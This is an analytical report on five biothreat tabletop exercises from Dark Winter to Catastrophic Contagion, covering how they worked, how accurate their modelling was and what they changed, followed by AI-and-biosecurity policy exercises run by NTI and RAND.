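# Biothreat Tabletop Exercises, from Dark Winter to Catastrophic Contagion, as Templates for AI Wargames

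## How the five biothreat exercises worked and what they found

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people play decision-makers in a fictional crisis and say what they would do, without moving real resources. Between 2001 and 2022, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre in Baltimore, and its partners ran five of them about a smallpox attack or a new pandemic: Dark Winter, Atlantic Storm, Clade X, Event 201 and Catastrophic Contagion. The centre had another name in 2001, and its leaders belonged to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center in 2005, but it counts all five as its own. In each exercise, senior figures watched invented news reports and argued about issues such as vaccines, borders and schools.

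Other organisations now run similar exercises in which officials and experts work through fictional AI crises. The biothreat series is a useful comparison because it is older, its organisers published a lot of their material, and it can be checked against a real pandemic that has since occurred.

### Some vocabulary

In a tabletop exercise, players make decisions, such as who should find beds for patients, but nobody has to carry them out. In a functional exercise, organisations work through their real emergency procedures but only simulate the movement of people and supplies. In a full-scale exercise, they actually move them. *Lessons Learned from a Full-Scale Bioterrorism Exercise* (Hoffman and Norton, 2000) describes Topoff, a full-scale exercise held in Denver in May 2000. For four days, officials and the staff of three hospitals responded to an imaginary release of plague bacteria at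 the city's performing arts centre, with more than 2,000 people ill in the scenario.

A wargame is a game in which players with different aims make decisions that change what happens next. But people use the word loosely. The organisers of Dark Winter, for example, called their tabletop exercise a war game.

Exercises proceed in moves, which are rounds each set at one moment in the scenario (Dark Winter's organisers called them "segments"). During a move, the organisers hand out injects, which are new pieces of information such as a briefing, a memo or a news clip. Someone then decides what follows from the players' actions. This is called adjudication, and it can rely on a facilitator's judgement, rules or dice. Scripted scenarios need much less adjudication because the organisers fix the main events in advance.

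### Dark Winter

Dark Winter took place on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington. Four organisations contributed to it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page. John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had the idea. Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies designed and wrote the exercise with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a non-profit research institute. The Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, in Oklahoma City, paid for it.

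The players formed the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. Several others played roles they had once held, including James Woolsey as CIA director and William Sessions as FBI director. Frank Keating, the sitting governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Working journalists from NBC, CBS, the BBC and *The New York Times* played the press, and about 60 observers watched. The organisers listed fourteen participants on their web page but twelve in their later article, perhaps because some of the cast had only supporting parts.

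The scenario consisted of three council meetings over 13 days. The full script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), sets them on 9, 15 and 22 December 2002. The first meeting was supposed to be about Iraqi troops massing near Kuwait, but Nunn opened it by announcing that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had confirmed smallpox in Oklahoma City.

Smallpox suited the organisers' purpose well. It no longer exists in nature, so a single case almost certainly means an attack. It had no treatment and kills about 30% of patients. Routine vaccination in the US had stopped in 1972, which left an estimated 80% of the population susceptible. Because the incubation period is around two weeks, the attackers were long gone by the time the first patients showed a rash, and the people they had infected could have travelled anywhere.

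Information reached the players through four kinds of inject:

- **Briefings** opened each meeting and later laid out policy options. The organisers delivered most of them in person, in the roles of deputies and special assistants.
- **Memos** went to particular players during the discussion.
- **Newspaper summaries** covered the days that had passed between meetings.
- **Video news clips** broke in at five points.

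The memos gave each player information the others needed, and each player had to judge when to bring it up. Only the CIA director learned that villages around a suspected Iraqi laboratory had emptied, and only the attorney general received the legal brief on quarantine and martial law and, later, the reports of people illegally detained in isolation wards.

### Twelve million doses

The same decision came up at all three meetings. At the first, Keating told the council he was about to appear on camera and wanted to promise vaccine to all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours. The organisers had written that request into his opening remarks, so it was in effect another inject.

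The country had 12 million doses, and a contract for 40 million more would not deliver any until 2004. Keating was asking for 29% of the stock to cover a little over 1% of the national population, which Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, gave as 280 million. Oklahoma had 20 confirmed cases at that point, and Georgia and Pennsylvania had suspected cases. Making the same promise to all three states would have taken about 24 million doses, twice the supply.

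The timing made things worse. Vaccine protects people only in the first three to five days after exposure, and the briefers put the attack at 1 December, eight days earlier. It was already too late for the people in the original cloud. The doses could only help those whom these people would go on to infect, and there are two ways to reach them. Ring vaccination means finding and vaccinating the contacts of each patient, which saves vaccine but fails if the tracers miss someone. Mass immunisation covers everybody in an area and uses up far more doses. O'Toole, playing the chair of the committee of deputies, offered the council three options:

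| Option | Who gets vaccine | Doses left | Drawback given in the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Directed | Contacts of patients and key personnel in affected states; 2.5 million doses held for the military | 8.9 million | May miss contacts; most of the public goes without |
| 2. Citywide | All residents of Oklahoma City, Atlanta and Philadelphia, plus contacts and essential personnel elsewhere; the same military reserve; 500,000 doses for new states once cases appear | 6.1 million | Impossible to repeat in more cities |
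| 3. Citywide, all states | As option 2, but with 125,000 doses to every state immediately | 1.4 million | Drains the stock and hands control of it to the states |

None of these gives Keating what he wanted. Even the generous ones stop at Oklahoma City, with 1.1 million people.

The script contains only what the organisers gave the players, so it doesn't record what they decided. But the second meeting, held the next morning and set six days later, strongly suggests what they chose. O'Toole reported that on 9 and 10 December vaccine had gone only to contacts, essential personnel and the military, which is option 1 or something close to it. Under political pressure, Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania then got a million doses each on 11 December, and twelve affected states got 500,000 each over the next few days. With 1.75 million for the troops and the National Guard, that left 1.25 million.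 These figures are slightly inconsistent, because they account for every missing dose and leave none for the contacts and health workers vaccinated at the start. By then the country had 2,000 cases and 300 dead, and a riot at a vaccination site in Philadelphia had killed two more.

By the third meeting, the vaccine had run out, including extra supplies from Britain and Russia, and new production was still at least four weeks away. There were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, 200 of them from the vaccine. At 100 contacts per patient, health workers would have had to trace 1.6 million people, so ring vaccination was no longer feasible, even with more doses.

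O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) write in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that the organisers worked the players' decisions into the scenario as far as they could, and that key decisions affected the outcome. That is probably true of details such as the size of the military's share, but it is harder to believe of the main course of events. The players seem to have picked the most sparing option available, and the stockpile still ran out because of events the organisers supplied. Dark Winter had some adjudication, but it was much closer to a scripted scenario than to a wargame.

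Over the 13 days the disease reached 25 states and 15 other countries, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, though O'Toole's last briefing in the script lists ten countries. She also showed the council a projection in which each generation of cases was ten times larger than the one before, reaching 30,000 by early January, 300,000 by 20 January and 3 million by 6 February, with a million dead. In her notes she called the numbers "highly speculative", and other researchers later disputed the assumptions behind them.

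Half an hour before the exercise ended, the players learned of anonymous letters to three newspapers. The writers demanded that US forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf within a week, threatened more attacks, and proved they were behind the smallpox attack with a genetic fingerprint of the strain. An Iraqi defector blamed Iraq, but no forensic evidence supported the claim. The exercise ended without a resolution, and everyone went into a 90-minute debriefing.

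### What the organisers concluded

The organisers published five findings:

1. A biological attack could threaten vital US security interests, through mass casualties, civil disorder, failing institutions, lost confidence in government and less freedom to act abroad.
2. The government's structure suits such a crisis badly. There are "fault lines" between federal, state and local authorities, between agencies, and between government and business.
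3. Hospitals, public health agencies and vaccine makers have no surge capacity, meaning no ability to handle a sudden jump in demand.
4. Dealing with the media will be an immediate problem at every level of government.
5. Containing a contagious weapon raises hard ethical, political, cultural, operational and legal questions.

The organisers built the third finding into the exercise as a premise, then reported it as a conclusion. The players saw a slide at the first meeting that read "No surge capacity in health care system". The premise may well have been correct (the vaccine figures reflected the real stockpile), but the former officials who played could not confirm it by discussing it.

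The second finding is better supported, because an exercise can show how people in authority behave when their powers overlap. So are several of the lessons that O'Toole and colleagues drew the following year from the players' comments and decisions, and from their later testimony and interviews. Leaders did not know what a bioterrorist attack would be like or what options they would have. They depended heavily on medical and public health experts. Federal and state priorities could conflict, and it was unclear who had authority over what. Leaders would need the public's trust, because ending an epidemic depends on how ordinary citizens act.

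This was a single run with about a dozen players, but it apparently affected them strongly. Nunn told a House hearing a month later, "You often don't know what you don't know until you've been tested."

### The four later exercises

**Atlantic Storm**, held on 14 January 2005, again simulated a smallpox attack, but with a summit of transatlantic leaders instead of a single government. Current and former officials from each country or organisation represented played the leaders, with Madeleine Albright, the former secretary of state, as the US president. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm* page, O'Toole and Inglesby, by then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity, organised it with the Center for Transatlantic Relations at Johns Hopkins and a network of European and North American experts.

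The vaccine shortage Keating had faced at the state level recurred among countries. CIDRAP's *Smallpox exercise shows shortages of vaccine*, a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, shows that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands had enough vaccine for everyone. Canada and Japan could cover about 20% of their people, Italy and Sweden about 10%, and Turkey 1%. Turkey demanded immediate shipments from its NATO partners. Albright answered that the American public objected to sharing vaccine with countries that had been unsupportive.

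The organisers built the imbalance into the scenario, like the shortage in Dark Winter, and prepared bulletins with the Turkish and Spanish requests. Albright's reply is the more interesting result because it came from a former chief diplomat of NATO's largest member and suggests that a NATO country short of vaccine could not simply count on its allies. The organisers' follow-up article, *Navigating the Storm*, recommended ways to improve national and international responses to attacks and fast-moving natural pandemics.

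**Clade X**, held on 15 May 2018, returned to Washington and to a simulated National Security Council, with ten players. Margaret Hamburg played the health secretary, as she had in 2001, and O'Toole, previously an organiser, played the secretary of homeland security. Another player, Susan Brooks, was a serving member of Congress. About 150 guests attended and anyone could watch on Facebook, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* page.

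In the Clade X scenario, a fringe group that wanted to shrink the human population engineered a new pathogen. It was a parainfluenza virus, a common cause of respiratory infections, modified to carry genetic elements of Nipah, a much deadlier virus. The first outbreaks were in Germany and Venezuela, and no vaccine existed. Within a year the virus had killed 150 million people, including 15 million in the United States, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018).

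The organisers built the day around ten policy questions, in a tighter format than Dark Winter's. Slides posted by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) show that the players watched a news video or heard a staff briefing, then discussed one question. They were asked, for example, whether the president should suspend air travel from Germany and Venezuela, and whether the United States should send a medical force with 750 staff and 330 beds to Venezuela. Nobody at the table played the president. The players gave advice, and at the next meeting staff reported what the president had decided. This design lets the players argue freely while the organisers keep the story on course.

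At the end of the day the organisers presented six policy goals for the United States:

- produce vaccines and drugs for new pathogens within months instead of years
- build a strong and lasting global health security system
- build a public health system at home that can manage a pandemic
- draw up a national plan for using all the country's healthcare resources in a catastrophe
- adopt an international strategy on research that increases pandemic risks
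- prepare the national security community for outbreaks

The organisers planned to review the players' unscripted discussion in the weeks that followed, so the goals cannot have come from any analysis of what the players did. They said openly that the exercise was meant to illustrate the decisions and policies a pandemic would demand.

**Event 201**, held on 18 October 2019, again broadened the range of participants, with business leaders playing alongside officials and public health experts. The World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation co-hosted it. In the scenario, a fictional coronavirus killed 65 million people. The hosts published seven recommendations on 17 January 2020, when a real coronavirus was already spreading in China.

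The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020) makes seven recommendations, which reflect the exercise's intended audience. Four are about commerce: governments should plan with companies to use essential corporate capabilities, travel and trade should continue, businesses should push for better preparedness, and international organisations should work to limit the economic damage. The other three call for larger international stockpiles, more support for making vaccines, treatments and tests quickly, and better ways to counter misinformation.

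**Catastrophic Contagion**, held on 23 October 2022, was the first exercise in the series after COVID-19. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran it with the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Gates Foundation at a conference in Brussels. The centre's *Catastrophic Contagion* page describes the players as Bill Gates and ten current and former health ministers and senior public health officials, from countries including Senegal, Rwanda, Nigeria, Singapore, India and Germany. They acted as an emergency advisory board to the WHO. The fictional disease was deadlier than COVID-19 and affected children and young people most severely.

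The main result was that participants disagreed over whether countries should restrict travel or close schools, even though they had just lived through a pandemic and several had been in charge of part of the response. This finding deserves more weight than most of those above, because the organisers could choose the question but not the answers. They concluded that leaders should practise making decisions with poor information early in an outbreak, when it may still be possible to contain it at its source.

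They also called for work on public trust and misinformation, for better systems to share scarce medical supplies, and for a standing international network of public health leaders. The last recommendation was for countries to set up something like the "Pandemic Corps" that the organisers had written into the scenario.

### What the five share

The players are senior figures, and most are out of office. They know how cabinet meetings work, and people in power listen to what they say afterwards. Nunn, for example, testified to Congress within weeks of Dark Winter. But former officials are guessing what current ones would do, and they play without the staff or political risk that current officials have.

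The exercises use news clips throughout, and Clade X had its own news network, GNN. A clip of a frightened crowd is much more effective than a briefing slide at showing players that the public already knows about the outbreak, and it forces them to think about what to tell the public as well as what to do.

The scripted outbreak gets worse from one meeting to the next. Cases rise even when players make sensible choices, as they seem to have done with the vaccine in 2001. Players therefore keep facing hard questions, and the final death toll can't be used to judge their decisions.

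Each exercise also led to public recommendations. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says that ordinary tabletop exercises mostly test one organisation's protocols, while these exercises are meant to educate senior leaders, the wider policy community and the general public.

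## How accurate the exercises were and what they changed

An exercise meant to educate senior leaders should be accurate. Dark Winter is the easiest of the five to check, because its organisers published the script and other researchers checked its numbers. It also has the best claim to have changed policy. The later exercises can be compared with COVID-19.

### The number behind a million deaths

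The transmission rate is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Each generation of cases is the previous one multiplied by the rate, so the rate's effect compounds. Suppose an attack infects 3,000 people and each of them infects ten more. The next three generations are 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million cases. If each person infects three others instead, the generations are 9,000, 27,000 and 81,000 cases. Lowering the rate from ten to three makes the last of these generations about 37 times smaller.

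The anthropologist Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, confirms that Dark Winter's designers assumed 3,000 initial infections and a transmission rate of ten, which fits the tenfold growth in O'Toole's last briefing. According to a slide in the script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the players were told that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, more than the designers had assumed, and that modern conditions would encourage spread. Barrett says the players did not know the assumptions behind the forecast, so they could not question them.

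A few months later, a team mostly from the CDC used a much lower rate in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001). Their model followed simulated patients day by day through four stages: incubating, feverish, visibly ill with a rash, and no longer infectious. Each day a patient had some probability of staying in the same stage, and the team took these probabilities from records of real cases where it could. The team started with 100 infected people and a transmission rate of 3, which it called "notably higher than most historical averages". The transmission rate affected the results more than any other number in the model, and doubling it multiplied the total cases after a year by more than a hundred.

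Their epidemic could also be stopped. Without any vaccine, isolating half of the patients with rashes each day ended it after about 2,300 cases if isolation began on day 30, or 6,800 if it began on day 45. Isolating only a quarter each day also ended it if vaccination cut transmission by a third, but only after a year and about 4,200 cases.

Duffy (2003), in the magazine *Backwoods Home*, explains why Dark Winter's designers chose a transmission rate of ten. They began with 34 occasions on which a traveller had brought smallpox into a country that no longer had it. Of these, 24 fell in winter, when smallpox spreads most readily, and from those the designers picked the six that most resembled their scenario. Those six had between 10 and 19 second-generation cases. Ten was at the bottom of that range, so the designers considered it conservative.

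It is conservative only compared with those six. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War and found a median initial transmission rate of 2, with a range from 0 to 38. But vaccination had already protected many of the people in those outbreaks, which lowers the average. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* describes a study that accounts for this and arrives at 4 to 6, rising to 10 or 12 in hospitals and among poor, crowded populations. The study attributes estimates of 10 to 20 to "atypical outbreaks".

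The table projects Dark Winter's 3,000 initial cases through three more generations of infection at each of these rates, assuming one death for every three cases, as in O'Toole's forecast.

| Transmission rate | Where the rate comes from | Cases in the last generation | Deaths in that generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dark Winter's designers | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | Middle of the range in CIDRAP | 375,000 | 125,000 |
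| 3 | Meltzer and colleagues | 81,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 | Median in Bhatnagar and colleagues | 24,000 | 8,000 |

The designers' favourite precedent, Yugoslavia in 1972, suggests that their rate of ten new infections per case is defensible only at the start of an outbreak that doctors have missed. A man returning from a pilgrimage infected 11 people, nobody recognised the disease, and 140 more fell ill, about 13 for each of the 11. But Barrett puts the whole outbreak at 174 infections, which leaves only about 23 later cases. On these figures, the rate dropped below 0.2 once the government responded.

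Dark Winter's forecast held the transmission rate at ten new cases per infected person until February, even though by then the country would have had eight weeks of closed schools, travel restrictions and doctors who knew what to look for. The fictional America had run out of vaccine, while Yugoslavia had enough for nearly everyone. That difference would justify a slower fall in the rate, but not a constant rate.

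Barrett also objects to how the designers used the Yugoslav outbreak. Kosovo's Albanians made up 5% of the population but 71% of the cases. They lived in a neglected region with poor clinics, where up to 30% of people in surveyed villages were unvaccinated. Yet the returning pilgrim infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus and none of the 21 members of his household. The transmission rate partly reflected how badly Yugoslavia served Kosovo, and the players heard nothing about that.

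The million deaths are not credible as a forecast, but the vaccine shortage is more credible. Meltzer and colleagues found that health workers in past outbreaks gave a median of 2,155 doses per case. At that ratio, 12 million doses would cover about 5,600 cases, and an attack that infected 3,000 people would exceed that number within one generation even if each case infected only three others. But the shortage depends on the size of the attack. The CDC team's modeled outbreak, which began with 100 infected people and reached 4,200 cases in all, would have needed only about 9 million doses.

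The organisers seem to have taken the criticism into account by 2005. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reports that Atlantic Storm used a ratio of one to three, and quotes an organiser who wanted figures that CDC officials would accept: "Frankly, it's a big enough problem as it is". The leaders in that exercise still fought over vaccine, so the conflict did not depend on a rate of ten.

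### Findings the organisers wrote in advance

Lack of surge capacity was one of several findings that the organisers had written into the scenario as premises. They also concluded that an attack could cause civil disorder and destroy confidence in government, but they had scripted the riots, the shootings and the poll in which most Americans thought the authorities had lost control. They had partly created the "fault lines" between agencies and levels of government, too. The attorney general learned from one memo that relations between the FBI and the federal emergency agency had deteriorated in several areas, and in another inject the governor of Texas closed the border with Oklahoma.

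The findings may still be true. Hospitals, for example, did run close to capacity. But an exercise's result counts as evidence only if the players could have changed it.

Some results came from the players rather than the script. Keating's request for vaccine was scripted, but Nunn told Congress that he had refused it in the interests of the nation. Barrett confirms that the council chose ring vaccination, and reports that at the next meeting it left isolation policy and the National Guard to individual states. O'Toole recalled in Pitt Med that one senior defence figure felt very tentative in his decisions for the first three-quarters of the exercise because the issues were so unfamiliar. His hesitancy was unscripted, and it supports the lesson that leaders did not know what such an attack would involve.

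People in Washington soon stopped making this distinction. In his July 2001 testimony, Nunn listed overloaded hospitals among the exercise's "unhappy discoveries" and told the committee as fact that each smallpox victim can infect ten to twenty others. He was repeating in good faith what he had learned in the briefings.

### What COVID-19 confirmed and what it didn't

Some of Dark Winter's injects from 2001 resembled what happened in the United States in 2020. In the exercise, hospitals ran short of masks, gowns and isolation rooms, and frightened staff stayed at home. Schools closed nationwide, states followed different travel policies, and governors criticised Washington. People sold fake cures online and attacked members of ethnic groups they blamed for the disease.

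The later exercises also included overwhelmed hospitals and poor coordination between governments, both of which occurred during the COVID-19 pandemic. The scepticism about travel bans in these exercises was right about late, partial bans, which do little, but strict bans can work very well for islands. The United States barred most foreign travellers from China in early February 2020 and still had a huge epidemic, much of it started by travellers from Europe. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders almost completely and kept the virus rare for well over a year.

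The exercises were most wrong about vaccines, which they treated as something leaders would have to ration or wait a long time for. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Clade X's organisers had called for new vaccines in months instead of years, but they had not asked their players to handle a scenario in which that happened.

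The exercises also did not prepare leaders for a large political movement against masks, closures and vaccines. In Dark Winter, crowds mobbed the clinics and a weeping mother begged police for a dose of vaccine, but by the summer of 2021 the United States had more COVID-19 vaccine than people willing to take it. The script included some resistance. Contacts of patients ignored requests to stay at home, and a civil liberties group sued Pennsylvania over compulsory vaccination. But most of the public pressure in the script was for tougher measures.

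The exercises also missed new variants and the length of the pandemic. Dark Winter covered 13 days, while the World Health Organization kept its COVID-19 emergency in force for more than three years. In that time, the virus changed enough to infect people whom vaccines had previously protected. Players who face one fixed pathogen over a few meetings have no reason to ask whether the public will still obey a rule in its second year.

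Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist who used to work at the Johns Hopkins centre, has argued for functional exercises. The American testing failure of early 2020, when the CDC sent out faulty test kits and laboratories lost weeks, supports her case. A player in a tabletop exercise can order a million tests and move on to the next question, but people have to try making and using the tests to find out that they don't work.

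Tom Inglesby, one of Dark Winter's designers and later the centre's director, argues that exercises should add pressure until a plan fails, so that organisers learn its limits. This is sensible, but the scripted exercises only partly did it. Dark Winter's script determined when the vaccine policy failed, regardless of the policy's real limits. To find those limits, organisers need a model in which a better decision delays the failure.

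### From Dark Winter to the vaccine stockpile

Dark Winter's organisers wanted to change policy, which helps explain why they chose a worst case. Lakoff's *Unprepared* quotes their aim of raising awareness among senior national security experts and prompting action, and Pitt Med describes the exercise as "intended to shock influential people in Washington".

Dark Winter changed little at first. In July 2001 Nunn gave the House committee twelve requests, including a fully built national drug stockpile, plans for a surge of hospital patients, modernised quarantine laws and more exercises for top officials. He also acknowledged that the Clinton administration had already arranged a contract for new smallpox vaccine. The exercise did not lead to that contract, which was for 40 million doses and was already in Dark Winter's script.

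After the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med. The magazine also reports that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of O'Toole and others briefing him. A few years later the country had 300 million doses, enough for everybody. Pitt Med belonged to the university that had just hired O'Toole, and the university had an interest in a good story. Still, the briefing is strong evidence that the exercise reached the people who made the decision.

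The Senate held its own hearing on 25 October 2001. Senators had planned it before September 11 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism*, 2002), but by the time they met, someone had posted anthrax to the Senate. The chair, Mary Landrieu, thanked her staff for organising the hearing without their usual rooms, phones and fax machines. After these attacks, Congress would probably have spent heavily on biodefence even without Dark Winter. Pitt Med concedes that few people had heard of the exercise before September, and that most of those who had were not very alarmed.

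Dark Winter more plausibly influenced what the money was spent on. The letters contained anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person, yet the government bought enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population. That choice may instead reflect the influence of D.A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox and founded the Johns Hopkins centre, and who became an adviser to the health secretary. He had been warning about smallpox for years and didn't need an exercise to be heard.

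The clearest link to a specific policy is the smallpox vaccination plan of December 2002, which covered about half a million troops, a similar number of health workers and eventually up to 10 million emergency workers. Scientific American reported that the plan was partly based on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had referred to Dark Winter several times. Relias Media's *Is fear of airborne smallpox behind the federal government's desire for more* reports that the government's vaccine advisers had received no specific assessment of the threat. They first expected to cover about 15,000 people, then saw estimates of half a million in the newspapers.

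Only about 40,000 civilians took the vaccine, and the plan largely failed. Health workers had to weigh a real risk of side effects against a disease that nobody had. Dark Winter may have helped to produce the plan. If it did, the plan's urgency came partly from a transmission rate that the government's own scientists had disputed a year earlier.

The scenario also implicated Iraq, which Barrett criticises as a political agenda that could discredit the exercise's other lessons. No document reviewed here links Dark Winter to the decision to invade in 2003, but the organisers gave influential people a vivid picture of a fictional Iraqi biological attack.

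Later exercises had less visible effects. The Johns Hopkins centre ran Clade X again in 2019 with members of Congress, who could vote to fund preparedness. This shows that the exercise reached legislators, but not that it changed any budget. When COVID-19 arrived a year later, the United States still had no reliable way to expand hospital capacity, a weakness that Dark Winter's organisers had listed in 2001.

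Government exercises suggest the problem is general. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a large functional exercise about an influenza pandemic, and its draft report that October described confusion over who was in charge and shortages of supplies. Both recurred within months. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had failed to learn enough from past exercises. Functional exercises may find more faults than tabletop ones, but governments still have to fix them.

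### Event 201 and the conspiracy claims

Event 201 simulated a coronavirus pandemic about two months before the first reports of COVID-19. People on social media soon claimed that the exercise had predicted the pandemic, or that its hosts had planned it. The involvement of Bill Gates's foundation made these claims more attractive to people already suspicious of him.

The Johns Hopkins centre replied on 24 January 2020 that the exercise was not a prediction, that the organisers had made this clear at the time, and that the inputs for the fictional virus did not resemble the new virus. It added that it was not now forecasting 65 million deaths. Anyone designing a pandemic exercise in 2019 also had good reason to pick a coronavirus, because coronaviruses had caused the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the MERS outbreak of 2012.

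The features that make these exercises persuasive also made the false claim easy to spread. A convincing news clip about a fictional outbreak looks like evidence once someone cuts off the label, and a precise death toll looks like a forecast. Keeping the exercises secret would probably have been worse, because the public recordings let anyone check that the players were discussing how to respond to an outbreak. A better precaution is to mark every clip as fictional and publish the assumptions and their sources on the day of the exercise.

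The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's Dark Winter page now also has a notice at the top stating that the inputs used to model the outbreak's impact "were fictional". Further down, the page still gives 10 to 20 infections per victim as a historical figure.

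## AI exercises that put players in a simulated crisis meeting

Sam Nunn is the clearest link between the biothreat exercises and the AI ones. In 2001, the year he played the president in Dark Winter, Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington. Nunn was its chief executive for 16 years, until June 2017, according to NTI. In *Senator Nunn testifies before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, he told the senators about Dark Winter and then described what his new foundation would do about biological weapons.

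NTI later ran its own tabletop exercises around the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political and military leaders. Nunn took part in the one on 14 February 2019, according to NTI's *Tabletop Exercise for Senior Global Leaders on International Response*. NTI's *Tabletop Exercise on International Response to Deliberate Biological Events* (2019) also lists Chris Elias of the Gates Foundation, which co-hosted Event 201 eight months later, as a participant. Elizabeth Cameron helped organise the 2019 exercise and returned as a player in 2025. NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre were among the hosts of a shortened Clade X for congressional staff, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

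Margaret Hamburg, who played the health secretary in Dark Winter and Clade X, ran NTI's biological programme in its early years, so NTI's founders knew the biothreat exercises firsthand. That doesn't prove that anyone copied a particular feature of them, and neither she nor Nunn played in 2025.

### The 2025 Munich exercise

The February 2025 exercise was the fifth in the Munich series. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-move scenario for 14 players and two co-chairs.

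In the first move, set on 15 July 2026, an unusual outbreak in the fictional country of Ankovia had killed 821 people and reached 12 other countries. Four weeks later, in the second move, almost 10,000 people were dead, and investigators had traced the virus to KILL-9, an apocalyptic extremist group that had used AI biology tools to engineer it. The third move was set a year later, when more than 850 million people had caught the virus and 60 million had died. The players now became members of an international commission of inquiry set up to recommend how to prevent another such attack.

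Dark Winter's players had to manage the outbreak, whereas the players in Munich mostly discussed the AI tools and how to control them. The pandemic gave them a reason to care about these issues, but they had no real part in fighting it.

The players in NTI's exercise couldn't have changed the death toll, which came from a model built with the consultancy Deloitte. The model started with a transmission rate of 2.4, which masks and social distancing cut by 40%, to 1.44, on day 30. Each generation of infections is then still up to 44% larger than the one before, and nothing else in the model prevents infections until a vaccine arrives on day 400. The starting rate of 2.4 is much easier to defend than Dark Winter's ten, because it comes from recent outbreaks of a related natural virus, and NTI published it with its source in an appendix.

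The vaccination rate in the appendix also looks wrong. It is set at 4 million doses a day worldwide, which Severance and colleagues call close to the peak during COVID-19. But the world gave roughly 9 billion doses in 2021, an average of about 25 million a day. At 4 million a day, it would take more than five years to vaccinate the model's 7.9 billion people. The low rate hardly affects the 60 million deaths, because the scenario ends as the vaccine comes in, but it would need correcting if the model were reused for a longer exercise.

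Severance and colleagues report six findings:

1. The scenario is plausible, and worth acting on soon.
2. AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons and raising the harm they could do.
3. Existing security arrangements can't handle the threat, but there are many points at which to intervene.
4. The developers of AI biology tools can lead the work on safeguards.
5. Countries need an official international forum on these risks.
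6. Safeguards should not place undue limits on beneficial science.

The first two are close to the scenario's premises. The players watched an AI-assisted attack succeed and then agreed that such an attack was plausible. But they were free to disagree, and on some points they did. Some argued that AI does little to remove the practical obstacles to making a weapon, and one thought that governments wouldn't need AI's help.

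The most informative results come from the third move, when players judged six measures on effectiveness, feasibility and how much useful research they would hold back.

| Measure | The players' verdict |
|---|---|
| Managed access, which means checking who may use the most powerful tools | The most promising; moderately to highly effective, and feasible |
| Incentives, such as research grants that depend on following safety rules | Supported, especially at national level |
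| Screening built into the tools | Valuable but immature; one player said current versions "aren't very good" |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to adopt, but doubtful against a determined attacker |
| Penalties | Sharply divided |
| Controls on the data used to train the tools | The least popular; most would reject them or explore them only in limited cases |

The organisers wrote this list of options, but the players could and did reject some of them, so the verdicts are evidence of what these 14 people thought. Two of the players came from Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, and several players cited the DNA industry's voluntary screening as a model for AI. None of the players worked for a company that builds the leading general AI models.

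The four recommendations came from Severance and colleagues alone, who warn that the players may not share them. They want governments, industry and philanthropists to fund research on safeguards, and more countries to set up AI safety institutes that also cover biology. They also call for wider use of AI in detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines, and for a global platform to spread good practice. Their example of such a platform is the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI itself founded. After the previous Munich exercise, in 2022, NTI also "independently developed" recommendations from the discussions of 22 leaders. The exercises seem to serve partly to put the organisers' existing ideas in front of influential people. That is reasonable, but it makes the recommendations weaker evidence than the verdicts in the table.

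### RAND's two-hour crisis meetings

RAND, a large American research organisation, uses a similar format for a different reason. Its exercises are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition. RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, so it wants to learn in advance what officials would need in one.

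Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, set out how a session works:

1. Between ten and 16 players sit down as the Principals Committee, the president's top security officials meeting without the president. A facilitator plays the national security advisor. The players defend the interests of their assigned departments but don't have to imitate the people who really run them.
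2. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. Anything the scenario doesn't mention stays as it is today.
3. The players ask questions, argue about aims and about the options their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a course to the president.
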